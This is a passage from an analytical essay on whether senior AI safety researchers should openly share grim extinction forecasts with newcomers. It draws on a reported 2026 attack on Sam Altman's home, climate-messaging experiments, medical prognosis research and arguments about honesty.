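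The more serious case is the attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 10 April 2026. *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), an FBI agent's sworn statement, alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama threw a lit Molotov cocktail before dawn and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. Nobody reported any injuries. Less than 90 minutes later, he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police found incendiary devices and a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and listed the names and addresses of AI executives and investors.

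Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, has pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. He also faces federal charges, the more serious of which carries 5 to 20 years in prison, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported in July that he was awaiting a preliminary hearing. His lawyer said he had acute psychosis at the time and was now being treated.

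Nothing in the complaint suggests that he worked in AI safety research. The campaign group PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that he joined its public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, though moderators warned him about one they found ambiguous. He had no role in the group and attended none of its events. Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reports that Stop AI said he had never been a member.

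If the allegations are true, he was a young man who feared extinction and turned to violence. It is much less clear whether a prominent pessimist's words led him to do so. The complaint doesn't mention any writer or researcher who influenced him, but this is only weak evidence that nobody did, because Villalobos included just the facts needed to justify an arrest.

Several critics blamed pessimistic rhetoric anyway. NonZero Newsletter reports that Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter against AI alarmism, read some of his chat posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said the ideas of "the Doomers" have consequences. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, drew attention to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke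 Jenkins, asked the country to reflect on "often incendiary rhetoric" about AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Weiss-Blatt at least drew on what he had written, but posts that use the language of existential risk don't show what he would have done without it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (thezvi, 2026) that nobody knew how much the rhetoric had affected him and how much he had sought out the server because of what he already believed. If he was psychotic, as his lawyer says, his case is also weak evidence of how most frightened newcomers behave.

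Other incidents from the same weeks are even harder to connect to pessimism. Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun near Altman's home, but OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with him. Dawn's *Resentment around AI spurs violence against tech figures* (2026) reports that someone fired 13 bullets through the front door of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. *You can't trust violence* notes that it was unclear whether AI was a motive. People also object to data centres and AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction, and Mowshowitz expects most worries about AI-related violence over the next several years to have nothing to do with extinction.

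None of these cases shows a junior researcher turning violent because of a senior colleague's forecast. They provide almost no evidence about milder forms of rashness, such as a fellow dropping a sound project for a hopeless one or spending their savings on a scheme to save the world. Such choices are probably far more common, but they don't appear in court records.

### How the pessimists responded

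Well-known people who warn about AI condemned the attack on Altman almost immediately. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Soares wrote that "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones", directly answering the claim that people in a doomed world have nothing to lose.

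Yudkowsky gave the longest answer in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He argued that stopping one executive, researcher or company would not stop AI, because others would buy the same chips and find the same results a few months later. In his view, shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death, not save 5% of humanity. He thought that only a ban that applied everywhere could work, and that only states could enforce one, by using force that people can predict and avoid. He also argued that attacks by individuals would frighten the public and turn it against the cause.

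He compared violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer. Killing puppies doesn't cure cancer, so it makes no difference whether the parent is 10% or 99.9% sure that the cancer is terminal. On this view, the senior researcher's p(doom) doesn't affect the case against violence. One commenter agreed with the conclusion but thought the comparison wouldn't persuade someone like the attacker, who probably believed that Altman was helping to cause the race and that removing him would gain time. The commenter suggested that a better comparison would be attacking something people associate with cancer.

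The evidence that violence fails is reasonably good, though it doesn't concern AI. A commenter who had reviewed research on protests was 80% confident that violent protests don't work, 90% confident that peaceful ones do, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. *You can't trust violence* warns that the best-known research concerns movements for independence or regime change, so it is unclear how well the results apply to a campaign about one technology.

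Yudkowsky also warned "impressionable young people who may consider themselves humanity's defenders" that some supporters of faster AI development were taunting them to turn violent because violence would help the side favoring faster development. Mowshowitz collected examples of people telling those who fear extinction that they must be cowards or liars if they weren't willing to attack anyone. The argument that doom justifies anything therefore often comes from the pessimists' opponents, and the best-known pessimists reject it. A newcomer could still believe the pessimists' forecast and accept the conclusion their opponents draw from it.

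PauseAI argued that movements like its own make violence less likely because they give frightened people something peaceful to do and someone to urge restraint. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama's case doesn't support it much. He had access to such a community for two years, although he seems to have taken little part in it.

Yudkowsky refused to conclude that people should stop talking about extinction. Leaders should ask their followers to behave, he wrote, but mental illness is too common for anyone to expect this to work every time, and a society can't let a possible madman decide what others may discuss. This is a good reply to people who want silence, but it doesn't settle which words to use. Mowshowitz was more critical on that point. He defended stating a high p(doom), but he wanted a small number of advocates to stop calling AI developers murderers or saying that the companies had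 brought violence on themselves, even if they believed it.

### The risk of false reassurance

Reassuring newcomers has risks too. Someone who believes that alignment is nearly solved has little reason to work on its hardest parts. In 2022 Yudkowsky defended MIRI's failed research by asking whether it should have picked "easy irrelevant fake problems" where it could appear to make progress. A reassured newcomer might choose such problems without realising it, or help an AI company build more powerful systems, believing that somebody else is handling safety.

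Yudkowsky thinks misplaced optimism is already common at the top of the industry. He argued in 2026 that AI companies' founders and investors have their jobs partly because they can't see the difficulties. His example was Elon Musk's plan to build a superintelligence that values truth and will therefore, supposedly, keep humans alive as a useful source of it.

His argument against violence, however, also suggests that one complacent newcomer can do only limited harm. If other people would quickly replace a researcher who left an AI company, a researcher who joins one may not speed it up much either. The harm is greater if the newcomer would otherwise have done safety work that few people can do, or if reassurance spreads so widely that hardly anyone asks for stricter rules. Nobody has counted the people who went into complacent or harmful work because of reassurance, so its effects are even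 harder to measure than those of pessimism.

Yudkowsky was nevertheless willing to leave some readers reassured. He advised those who preferred the comforting view to keep any small probability that he was right in "a safe corner" of their minds, and to act on it only by staying out of the gloomy people's way. That advice might keep them away from desperate schemes, but it wouldn't stop them from taking jobs at the companies he expects to destroy the world.

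## What climate science and medicine show about delivering bad forecasts

Neither Greenberg's survey nor the comments on Yudkowsky's post can separate the effect of a senior researcher's forecast from everything else that might frighten or exhaust a junior one. Climate researchers have run a kind of experiment that AI safety lacks, in which they randomly assign people to read either a grim message or something else and compare what the two groups do. Doctors have studied what happens when they tell patients that they will probably die soon. Both situations differ from that of a student who has just read that humanity is doomed, so some findings apply better than others.

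### A gloomy text in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. Each participant either read an unrelated passage from *Great Expectations* or received one of 11 interventions, short texts or exercises meant to encourage action on climate change. One deliberately gloomy intervention told readers who worried about melting glaciers and starving polar bears that they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible" within a young adult's lifetime.

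Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could do a tedious task to have real trees planted. Each page showed 60 numbers, and participants had to find those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

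The gloomy text increased willingness to share climate information by 12.1%, more than any other intervention, and it did so even among people who doubted climate change. But its readers planted fewer trees than the control group, who had read a passage from Dickens. It also seemed to reduce support for climate policies among participants with low to moderate belief in climate change.

This seems to fit critics' fear that public pessimism gets people to talk but makes them less willing to work. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that the text may have made planting a few trees seem futile. They also suggest that participants may have had less time and patience left, because the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest. Two of these weren't gloomy. One invited people to join others in cutting emissions, and the other asked them to write a letter telling a child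 what they had done for the planet. Some of the reductions remained after the researchers adjusted for time, so impatience may not fully explain them.

The number of people who share a grim message, or who commented on "Death With Dignity", is a poor guide to how many will work harder because of it. In a linked study, academics and members of the public predicted the results for American participants. The academics did better than the public on beliefs and policy support, but neither group could accurately predict the effects on tree planting. Senior AI safety researchers who feel sure that pessimism inspires or discourages newcomers may be no better at predicting its effects.

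Participants in the experiment rated their belief in climate change at about 86 out of 100 on average, so most already accepted the danger, as most people entering AI safety do. But they read one text by strangers and did the task minutes later. A junior researcher may hear the same forecast for years from someone they admire, who might also decide whether to hire them. That could have a much larger effect, and possibly one in a different direction.

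The gloomy text also covers only part of what pessimists say. The passages Vlasceanu and colleagues quote describe how bad climate change could become. Yudkowsky told his readers that every known remedy will fail, and the quoted passages contain no such claim.

### Fear, hope and the belief that one can help

*Climate Catastrophe*, a study of frightening climate messages, describes the extended parallel process model, a theory that people disengage from such messages unless they also learn what they can do about the danger. Han, Xie and colleagues tested related ideas in *Hope mingled with fear*, using three online experiments with 429, 762 and 1,669 usable responses. People were readier to act when they saw a greater threat and when they had a stronger sense of "efficacy", the belief that action can make a difference. Both fear and hope played a part. If this is right, a senior researcher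 can frighten newcomers without discouraging them if the newcomers also see something useful to do.

Making people more hopeful seems to achieve little by itself. *Hopium or empowering hope?* (2023) combines 46 studies of hope and engagement with climate change. Engagement includes taking action, intending to act, and supporting policies. The table shows the results of the experiments. The effect size, d, is the difference between two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts d into the share of the comparison group that an average recipient of the message would outscore, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

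| Type of hopeful message | Effect (d) | Share outscored |
|---|---|---|
| All types together | 0.08 | 53% |
| Society can deal with climate change | 0.05 | 52% |
| You can personally make a difference | 0.18 | 57% |
| In-depth treatments | 0.49 | 69% |
| Conditions can stay as they are if people act | −0.18 | 43% |

A message with no effect would score 50%, so most of these messages barely worked. The two largest effects each come from only two comparisons. Once the researchers excluded one outlier, messages that raised hope more did not raise engagement more. Only 3 of the 24 experiments measured engagement at a later time, and one of the 46 studies concerned committed climate activists, probably the closest equivalent to people in AI safety.

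The surveys in the same analysis suggest that the kind of hope matters. People who were hopeful about taking action themselves were more engaged (a correlation of 0.40), while people who were hopeful because they didn't think climate change was a problem were less engaged (−0.40). These are only correlations, and taking action may itself make people hopeful. Some of Greenberg's respondents found that their work relieved their hopelessness.

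A larger experiment gives more support to messages about efficacy. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. The most consistently effective one stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part, and it raised climate advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, tested another 17 on 7,624 US adults and found some that encouraged both sharing and action without the backfire seen in the 63-country experiment. However, they measured intentions, which are much easier to change than behavior.

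Encouragement can also have drawbacks. In *Can you picture it?*, Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) showed US adults descriptions of futures in which humanity deals with climate change or fails to. They found that the positive descriptions had risks as well as benefits, and they warn that readers may resist a message by thinking of reasons it is wrong. AI safety researchers spend much of their time finding flaws in hopeful plans, so they are likely to respond to vague reassurance in the same way.

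Stressing people's personal responsibility doesn't seem to help either. Tobias Brosch and Mario Herberz of the University of Geneva combined 71 studies with 216,000 participants, according to Sustainability Online's *Emotion can be more effective than scientific information in promoting climate action*. Almost all of the 15 strategies they compared had some positive effect. The exception was messages that stressed responsibility, such as "success depends largely on you", which had little or no effect and may have made people resist. Telling a new fellow that the fate of the world rests on people like them may therefore not motivate them.

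Other experiments suggest that anxiety or emotional language may not always be the problem. In *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, people who felt more anxious about climate change also put more effort into reducing it. This is also a correlation, because researchers can randomly assign people a frightening exercise but not a level of anxiety. People who care more about the environment may be both more anxious and more willing to work.

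In *The role of emotion in climate change communication*, 3,463 people listened to either a control message or one of six messages about extreme weather, some neutral and some emotional in content or delivery. All six increased worry by about the same amount. This suggests that senior researchers may not make listeners much less worried by stating the same p(doom) in a calmer tone. But the study didn't test the framing that critics disliked most in Yudkowsky's post, which was more resigned than emotional.

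A junior researcher also has an unusual chance to act, because AI safety is small enough that one capable newcomer might matter, whereas eight trees make no noticeable difference to the climate. Theories of efficacy would therefore predict that a grim forecast motivates a newcomer more than it motivates the public, and the 2022 post did motivate some of its readers. But the programmes reject most of their applicants. Someone who accepts a high p(doom) and then gets ten rejection letters has the fear without the chance to act, and a fellow who hears that all existing research is useless is in much the same position. On these theories, a forecast is most likely to harm people like these.

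### Telling patients that they will die

Many cancer doctors worry, like the critics of public pessimism, that a bad forecast will make people needlessly hopeless or upset. *Discussions of Life Expectancy and Changes in Illness Understanding* reports that they often hesitate to share a prognosis for this reason. Patients can remain badly misinformed as a result. The same paper cites a study in which 69% of patients with advanced lung cancer and 81% of those with advanced colorectal cancer believed their chemotherapy was meant to cure them.

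In *Outcomes of Prognostic Disclosure* (2015), Enzinger and colleagues surveyed 590 people whose advanced cancer had progressed despite chemotherapy. Of these, 71% wanted to know their life expectancy, but only 17.6% recalled a doctor giving them an estimate. Those who recalled an estimate were no sadder or more anxious than the others after the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, and they rated their relationship with their doctor no worse.

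That result is correlational. Doctors may be more willing to give a prognosis to patients who seem likely to cope, which would hide any distress the news caused. The study also relied on patients' memories, and those who found the conversation unbearable may have been less likely to remember it.

Patients who receive a prognosis seem to understand their situation better. *The Effect of Prognostic Communication on Patient Outcomes in Palliative Cancer Care* reviews 13 studies of disclosure. Five examined patients' understanding of their prognosis, and all five found it was better when doctors had disclosed the prognosis, although two of them used partly the same patients. These findings are also associations. Patients who already understand their illness may ask more direct questions, which could lead doctors to disclose more.

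A trial can avoid some of these problems by changing how doctors talk. *Giving information strategically and transparently* describes a pilot in which oncologists learned to explain a prognosis more clearly. There was no statistically significant increase in their patients' depression or anxiety, or worsening of the patients' relationships with their doctors. This is mildly reassuring, but the patients' gains in understanding weren't statistically significant either, so the pilot may have been too small to detect harm.

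It may also help to find out first whether a patient is ready to hear a prognosis. *Prognostic understanding interventions in patients with advanced cancer* reviews attempts to improve patients' understanding, and some of its most promising results come from a trial in which staff kept checking how much each patient wanted to know and corrected misunderstandings as they arose. The patients understood their prognosis more accurately and kept that understanding for longer. A doctor or mentor can do this in a private conversation, but someone who posts on a public forum doesn't know who will read the post or what state of mind they will be in.

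The medical evidence supports candor less strongly when the forecast itself is disputed. A doctor's estimate rests on records of many earlier patients with similar cancers. There are no past cases of advanced AI to base a forecast on, and experienced researchers disagree widely about p(doom). Believing a doctor therefore usually makes a patient's expectations more accurate, but believing one senior researcher may make a student's less accurate, depending on which researcher it is.

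A good outcome for a patient also differs from a good outcome for a researcher. A patient who accepts that death is near may sensibly choose comfort over more chemotherapy. Critics of public pessimism fear that junior researchers will similarly accept that humanity is doomed and spend their remaining years on something more pleasant than safety research. Studies of patients can show that people often bear terrible news without lasting distress or anger at the person who told them, but they can't show whether those people would then spend years trying to prevent what they were warned about.

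### Scientists who live with their own forecasts

Climate scientists are a closer match, because they produce grim forecasts and have to live with them while they keep working. Like people in AI safety, they may also find that friends and relatives don't share or understand their alarm.

Sapiains, Azócar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 249 climate researchers in Chile for *Climate change anxiety in the scientific community*. About 47% said they felt distress about climate change frequently or every day. Far fewer said it disrupted their lives. Half never had trouble sleeping because of it, and only 3.6% said it almost always or always interfered with their work or studies, though another 27% said it sometimes did. Their average score on a standard 1-to-5 scale of climate anxiety was 1.94.

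Younger researchers were more anxious than older ones. People with less than two years in the field averaged 1.98 on the scale and those with more than ten years averaged 1.70, a gap of nearly half a standard deviation. But the newcomers did not report significantly more disruption to their daily lives.

This fits the critics' view that newcomers are more vulnerable, but the survey questioned everyone only once, and the pattern could have arisen without senior scientists frightening anyone. Researchers may learn to cope over time. Or the most anxious may leave, so that those who remain after ten years are calmer on average even if nobody has become calmer. Sapiains and colleagues also point out that the generations may differ, and young people in general tend to worry more about climate change.

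Other surveys also find distress among senior climate scientists. *A scoping review of the impact of eco-distress and coping with distress* (Calabria and Marks, 2024) describes a survey of scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Of the 92 who answered, 61% reported anxiety, grief or distress because of climate change, and 21% felt this frequently. The 141 who didn't answer may have been less troubled. The 61% is close to the 54% of Greenberg's respondents who reported anxiety or worry, although the questions were different.

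Many climate scientists cope by distancing themselves from what they know. One was amazed by "how much I actually know but how much I can put aside". Others make dark jokes or keep the research separate from their lives at home. Hope and fear often coexist. An Australian project asked climate scientists to write letters about their feelings, and one analysis of 43 letters found 11 mentions of hopefulness, 13 of frustration and 9 of sadness.

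Some of the climate scientists interviewed had accepted that humanity had already lost the fight against climate change, and one spoke of "inner peace". This is the closest parallel in the climate literature to dying with dignity, and it suggests that people can accept defeat and remain in the field. The interviewer wondered whether this was acceptance or resignation. The interviews don't show whether the calmer scientists worked as hard as the others, which is what matters most for AI safety.

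Much of the distress also came from how others responded to the forecasts, rather than from the forecasts themselves. Climate scientists described relentless attacks from politicians and the media, and the pain of watching governments ignore their findings. An AI safety researcher whose warnings are mocked might feel much the same whether their p(doom) is 10% or 90%.

The comparison has two further limits. Mainstream climate scientists forecast serious harm, but not that everyone will probably die within a few years, so AI safety researchers who hear the worst AI forecasts may not be able to keep working as climate scientists do. New climate scientists can also examine the measurements and models behind a projection, and much of their training teaches them how, whereas newcomers to AI safety can rarely check a senior colleague's p(doom) this way.

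## The argument that colleagues are owed honest odds

Newcomers to AI safety can rarely check a senior colleague's p(doom), so they rely on the colleague to report it truthfully. Defenders of public pessimism have built a moral argument on this reliance. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Junior researchers choose projects and careers partly by what senior researchers believe.
2. A senior researcher who hides or softens a credence makes part of that choice for them.
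3. If people learn that senior researchers soften their odds, they will stop believing reassurances, including sincere ones.
4. So senior researchers should state their real odds.

Someone can accept this argument and still believe that hearing grim odds hurts people, because the claim is that juniors have a right to know the odds anyway. By the same reasoning, it would be wrong for an optimist to exaggerate the danger to attract recruits.

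There is decent evidence that some juniors choose this way. TsviBT went into decision theory mainly because Yudkowsky worked on it, and the MIT student turned away from alignment because of one post. Christiano told that student to stop deferring, and a critic could give everyone the same advice, since people who formed their own views would have less need of other people's odds. But a fellow with 8 to 12 weeks and a paper to finish can't work out a p(doom) from scratch, and even an independent thinker would want to know whether their most experienced colleagues expect the work to fail.

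### Yudkowsky's case against lying

In the 2022 post, an imaginary reader asks Yudkowsky whether to pretend that everything is fine, so that people can at least die smiling. He says no, and the reader asks for a practical reason. The reader suggests that calm people wouldn't get in the way, and that a faction could collect more resources by lying to its supporters about how much hope there was.

Yudkowsky answers that if good people lied, their words would become "meaningless as information-theoretic signals", and they could no longer coordinate with others or among themselves. He thinks that if humanity gets a chance to survive, it will come unexpectedly, and people will have to act on it together. A group that had spent years telling comforting stories would first have to retract them, and nobody would have a reason to believe it when it said there was now real hope. He also suspects that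 people who deceive others like this have mostly lost touch with reality themselves.

This argument holds whatever his own p(doom) is, because even a researcher who puts the risk at 5% needs colleagues to believe them in an emergency. It does assume that people would discover or at least suspect the lies, since a lie nobody suspects doesn't damage trust. AI safety is a small field where people talk to each other a lot, so few lies would go unsuspected for long.

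Yudkowsky made one odd exception when he let readers take the post as an April Fool's joke. *Meta-Honesty*, which sets out his code of honesty, allows jokes but forbids saying something false when listeners will probably go on believing you meant it. Readers who accepted the reassurance that the post was a joke would have gone on believing it, as Yudkowsky seems to have wanted, and the people he was reassuring were the most likely to miss his hints that he was serious.

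### How silence changes the average

Researchers can mislead newcomers without lying. Suppose a field has ten senior researchers, five who put p(doom) at 80% and five at 10%, for an average of 45%. The table shows how the average a newcomer hears changes as the pessimists fall silent one by one.

| Pessimists who stay quiet | Pessimists among those who speak | Average the newcomer hears |
|---|---|---|
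| 0 | 5 of 10 | 45% |
| 1 | 4 of 9 | 41% |
| 2 | 3 of 8 | 36% |
| 3 | 2 of 7 | 30% |
| 4 | 1 of 6 | about 22% |

Everyone who speaks has told the truth, yet the newcomer ends up with an estimate less than half the real average. Garfinkel's advice to rely on the average view of informed people would not help, because the newcomer is already doing that. Each silence also lowers the average the newcomer hears by more than the one before, from about 4 percentage points for the first to about 8 for the fourth. By then the remaining pessimist, who began as one of five, is the only person in the room who sounds alarmed, so speaking up is harder.

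Optimists can cause the opposite error. If four of them stay quiet to avoid looking complacent, the estimates the newcomer hears average about 68%.

In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture accused many people in AI safety of this kind of silence. They wrote that these people privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop but publicly supported "responsible scaling policies", a milder option in which a company promises to add safeguards or pause if its models become dangerous enough. As a result, people whom Leahy and Alfour tried to persuade kept telling them that theirs was a minority view. Leahy and Alfour added that people of lower status defer to how leaders behave, so a leader who is careful in public teaches others to be careful too.

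One participant in *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a published conversation, agreed that when people don't state their beliefs, it is harder for everyone else to be honest. But the accusations of lying and cowardice felt wrong to her. She had once made a very similar complaint, and had become more sympathetic to people who work with government after she moved to Washington.

### Soares's case for plain speech

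Yudkowsky argued mainly that lying would do harm, while Nate Soares, his colleague and co-author, argues that speaking plainly works. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares urges people to say what they believe about the danger "loudly and often", even if they work in policy. He thinks listeners notice shame, so mentioning extinction as if it were an embarrassing opinion encourages them to treat it as one.

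He uses "courage" to describe the content of a statement, not its tone. In the comments on *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, he approves of telling someone, "On my model, this is your most likely cause of death." He disapproves when a speaker who believes the danger is substantial says that it deserves attention even if the chance is very small. His test is whether speakers have named the main problem and said how dire they think it is.

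Soares's best evidence was the advance praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals. Five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. People only remotely connected to them, such as the economist Ben Bernanke, also responded well. Soares acknowledged that most celebrities who received unsolicited emails didn't answer. Most elected officials declined to comment, though some praised the book privately, and most people who work in AI also declined.

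He also described a dinner with an elected official at which he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest thing any of them said was that future AIs might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official reported much bigger worries and said superintelligence might wipe everyone out, starting in as little as three years.

One commenter thought this showed which worries officials receive well, rather than how to express them. Soares replied that the guests had wrongly assumed the milder worry would be more welcome. They had been bolder at later meetings, which seemed to him to work well. He suspects that people often mistake their own discomfort about saying something for evidence that it would go badly.

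Another of Soares's examples shows that such evidence can easily fit either view. SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, failed after he had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. One drafter concluded that the bill was slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it was too timid, because opponents talked about it as ordinary regulation of a growing industry. He acknowledged that the failure didn't favour either reading. When the endorsements came in, the drafter said they were "slightly breaking" their model of what people would accept, but was still unsure whether a bolder bill would have done better in 2023.

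This modestly supports speaking plainly to officials, but it hardly bears on junior researchers. The sample is only seven people, and even if Soares had picked them at random, the true share of enthusiasts could be anywhere from about 29% to 96%. A retired general can also praise a frightening book and go back to an unrelated life, while a fellow who believes it may have to spend the next ten years working on its subject. Most of the people in his account who work in AI, the group most like junior researchers, said nothing.

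His suspicion about discomfort may still apply to senior researchers who keep their odds from students. They may think they are protecting the students when they are mainly avoiding an unpleasant conversation.

### People who did not ask

A senior researcher can obey every rule against lying by saying nothing. In *Meta-Honesty*, Yudkowsky takes his own rule from the wizards in a novel by Ursula K. Le Guin, who never say anything false but may keep the truth to themselves. If juniors have a right to know senior researchers' odds, those researchers also have a duty to share them, which Yudkowsky's rule does not impose.

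*Deep Honesty*, a post by three anonymous writers, asks for more than the wizards' rule. It calls merely avoiding false statements "shallow honesty" and recommends explaining what you actually believe without trying to manage how listeners respond. It doesn't ask anyone to volunteer everything, though. It allows a speaker to hold something back out of kindness, and the writers think that being deeply honest all the time would be a mistake.

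Leahy and Alfour gave the strictest reply, writing that hiding beliefs "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things" is lying, whatever the intention. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that this isn't what people mean by a lie. The commenter added that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more achievable, as long as they don't hide their real preference elsewhere.

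The commenter is right about the word, but Leahy and Alfour are right that it matters what listeners will predictably conclude. Students learn nothing from a teacher's silence if they know that the teacher never gives personal odds, but the silence reassures them if they assume that anybody who expected extinction would mention it. A teacher who knows this and counts on it is trying to create a false impression, which is dishonest even under the narrower definition. *Deep Honesty* suggests telling people that you are avoiding a topic. Students who want the figure can then ask for it.

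In seven experiments with 3,883 participants, reported in *The surprising costs of silence*, speakers often thought it more ethical to leave information out than to tell a kind lie, while listeners often thought the reverse. Yudkowsky, who quotes the paper's abstract in *Meta-Honesty*, worried that his own rule might therefore do more for his conscience than for anybody else. Likewise, a senior researcher who feels scrupulous about keeping quiet may seem evasive to a junior one. But the finding doesn't show that juniors want the truth, because the experiments compared silence with a kind lie, not with painful honesty.

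The survey of patients with advanced cancer suggests that some people prefer not to know their odds. Anyone who appeals to juniors' right to choose should also respect the choice not to hear them. Defenders of the argument can agree and still say that the figure should be available, but a post with "death" in its title makes the figure harder to avoid.

### Sincere numbers that mislead

Odds given sincerely can still be wrong. If Garfinkel was right to suspect from Yudkowsky's record that Yudkowsky is overconfident, a newcomer who hears his real odds learns what he believes but gets the wrong idea of how large the danger is.

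A number also spreads more easily than the reasons for it. Hubinger gave no derivation when he wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) shows his post with about 40 million views two days later. The Next Web had to explain that this was a personal estimate, not a company forecast, that nobody can measure the probability of something unprecedented, and that many serious researchers put it far lower. A student who saw only the post would know that the figure came from the head of alignment science at a leading company, and might trust it for that reason alone.

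Confident delivery can make this worse. One commenter on Soares's essay argued that speakers usually shouldn't treat beliefs as obvious when their audience doesn't, because listeners then feel they have no opening to say "actually that's not obvious, why do you think that?" A junior researcher talking to a potential employer has even less of an opening. Soares agreed that speakers should consider what their listeners believe, and said he didn't want anybody to fake certainty. He wanted people whose own estimate is above 90% to stop sounding vague just because others say 25%, when both groups think the race to build superintelligence is reckless.

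Defenders can reply that the way to correct one overconfident estimate is for more researchers to give theirs, with reasons. The newcomer in the example gets the true average only if all ten researchers speak. A senior researcher who suspects that 90% is too high should lower their actual estimate, then report the lower figure sincerely. Hinton does something similar when he gives one figure for his own impression and a lower one that takes other people's opinions into account.

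A researcher who softens the odds for a student's benefit also has to predict how the student will react. *Deep Honesty* compares this to the winner's curse, the tendency of auction winners to have overestimated the item's value. Of all the things a speaker might say, the one they expect to work best is probably one whose effect they have overestimated. The climate experiments support this, since academics could not predict which messages would make people plant more trees.

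Hearing more estimates can correct an overconfident one only if people hear them all, and Valentine had heard mostly the short timelines in his community. Even if all ten researchers share their estimates, the most alarming one may reach the most newcomers.

### Colleagues and everyone else who is reading

People owe their colleagues things they don't owe strangers. A doctor tells a patient the prognosis but doesn't read it out in the waiting room. Anyone can read LessWrong, including a worried fifteen-year-old, and a senior researcher's duty to give colleagues honest odds doesn't obviously extend to that reader.

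*Deep Honesty* argues that a speaker with several audiences may be able to give only one of them the information it most wants, but can at least avoid manipulating the others. A commenter doubted even that, because different audiences understand the same words differently. Yudkowsky's colleagues, for example, knew his "0%" was loose talk, while other readers tried to work out how many zeros he meant.

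Defenders can reasonably count prospective researchers as colleagues, because people need the odds most before they join the field, when they are still members of the public choosing a degree or turning down another job. Private odds also tend to leak. If senior researchers gave grim odds to insiders and milder ones to everyone else, people who joined the field would eventually notice the difference.

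This answer justifies publishing the figure but not every way of presenting it, because a seventeen-year-old can learn that an expert puts p(doom) at 90% without also reading advice on how to die.

### Jacob Coxon's claim

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a series of posts. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it but were locked in a race. Coxon urged other researchers to consider calling for different conditions.

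He also wrote that company leaders and senior staff often speak carefully to the press "to sound sensible", but that in private he heard them admit to being afraid. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes the post in full. If he is right, newcomers who know senior researchers only from interviews have heard a milder version of their views.

Coxon had little to gain from exaggerating. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But he had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and he said he hadn't seen it compromise safety to stay ahead. Fortune (2026) complained that he offered few specifics, and the journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting". His claim about private fear is also vague. He named none of the people he had in mind, so nobody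 can compare what they told him with what they told reporters. The nearest thing to a private remark is in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), where Coxon recalls colleagues describing the next year or two as "crunch time for humanity".

Several people backed him up. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Anna Wang, also at Anthropic, called Coxon's worry common among her peers, and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, said many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. These statements confirm that staff are frightened, but they don't show that anyone says less in public than in private. Kumar (2025) reports in *'The people who control AI are oligarchs'* that Hinton did make that claim in July 2025, saying many people at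 big companies were "downplaying the risk publicly".

But many senior people have been frank. Lichtenberg (2026) points out that more senior and better-credentialed people had given the same warning at least four times since 2023. The July petition for a way to slow AI development had more than 1,300 signatures by Nolan's count, some of them from senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. According to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, even Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him" before publishing a plan to keep building.

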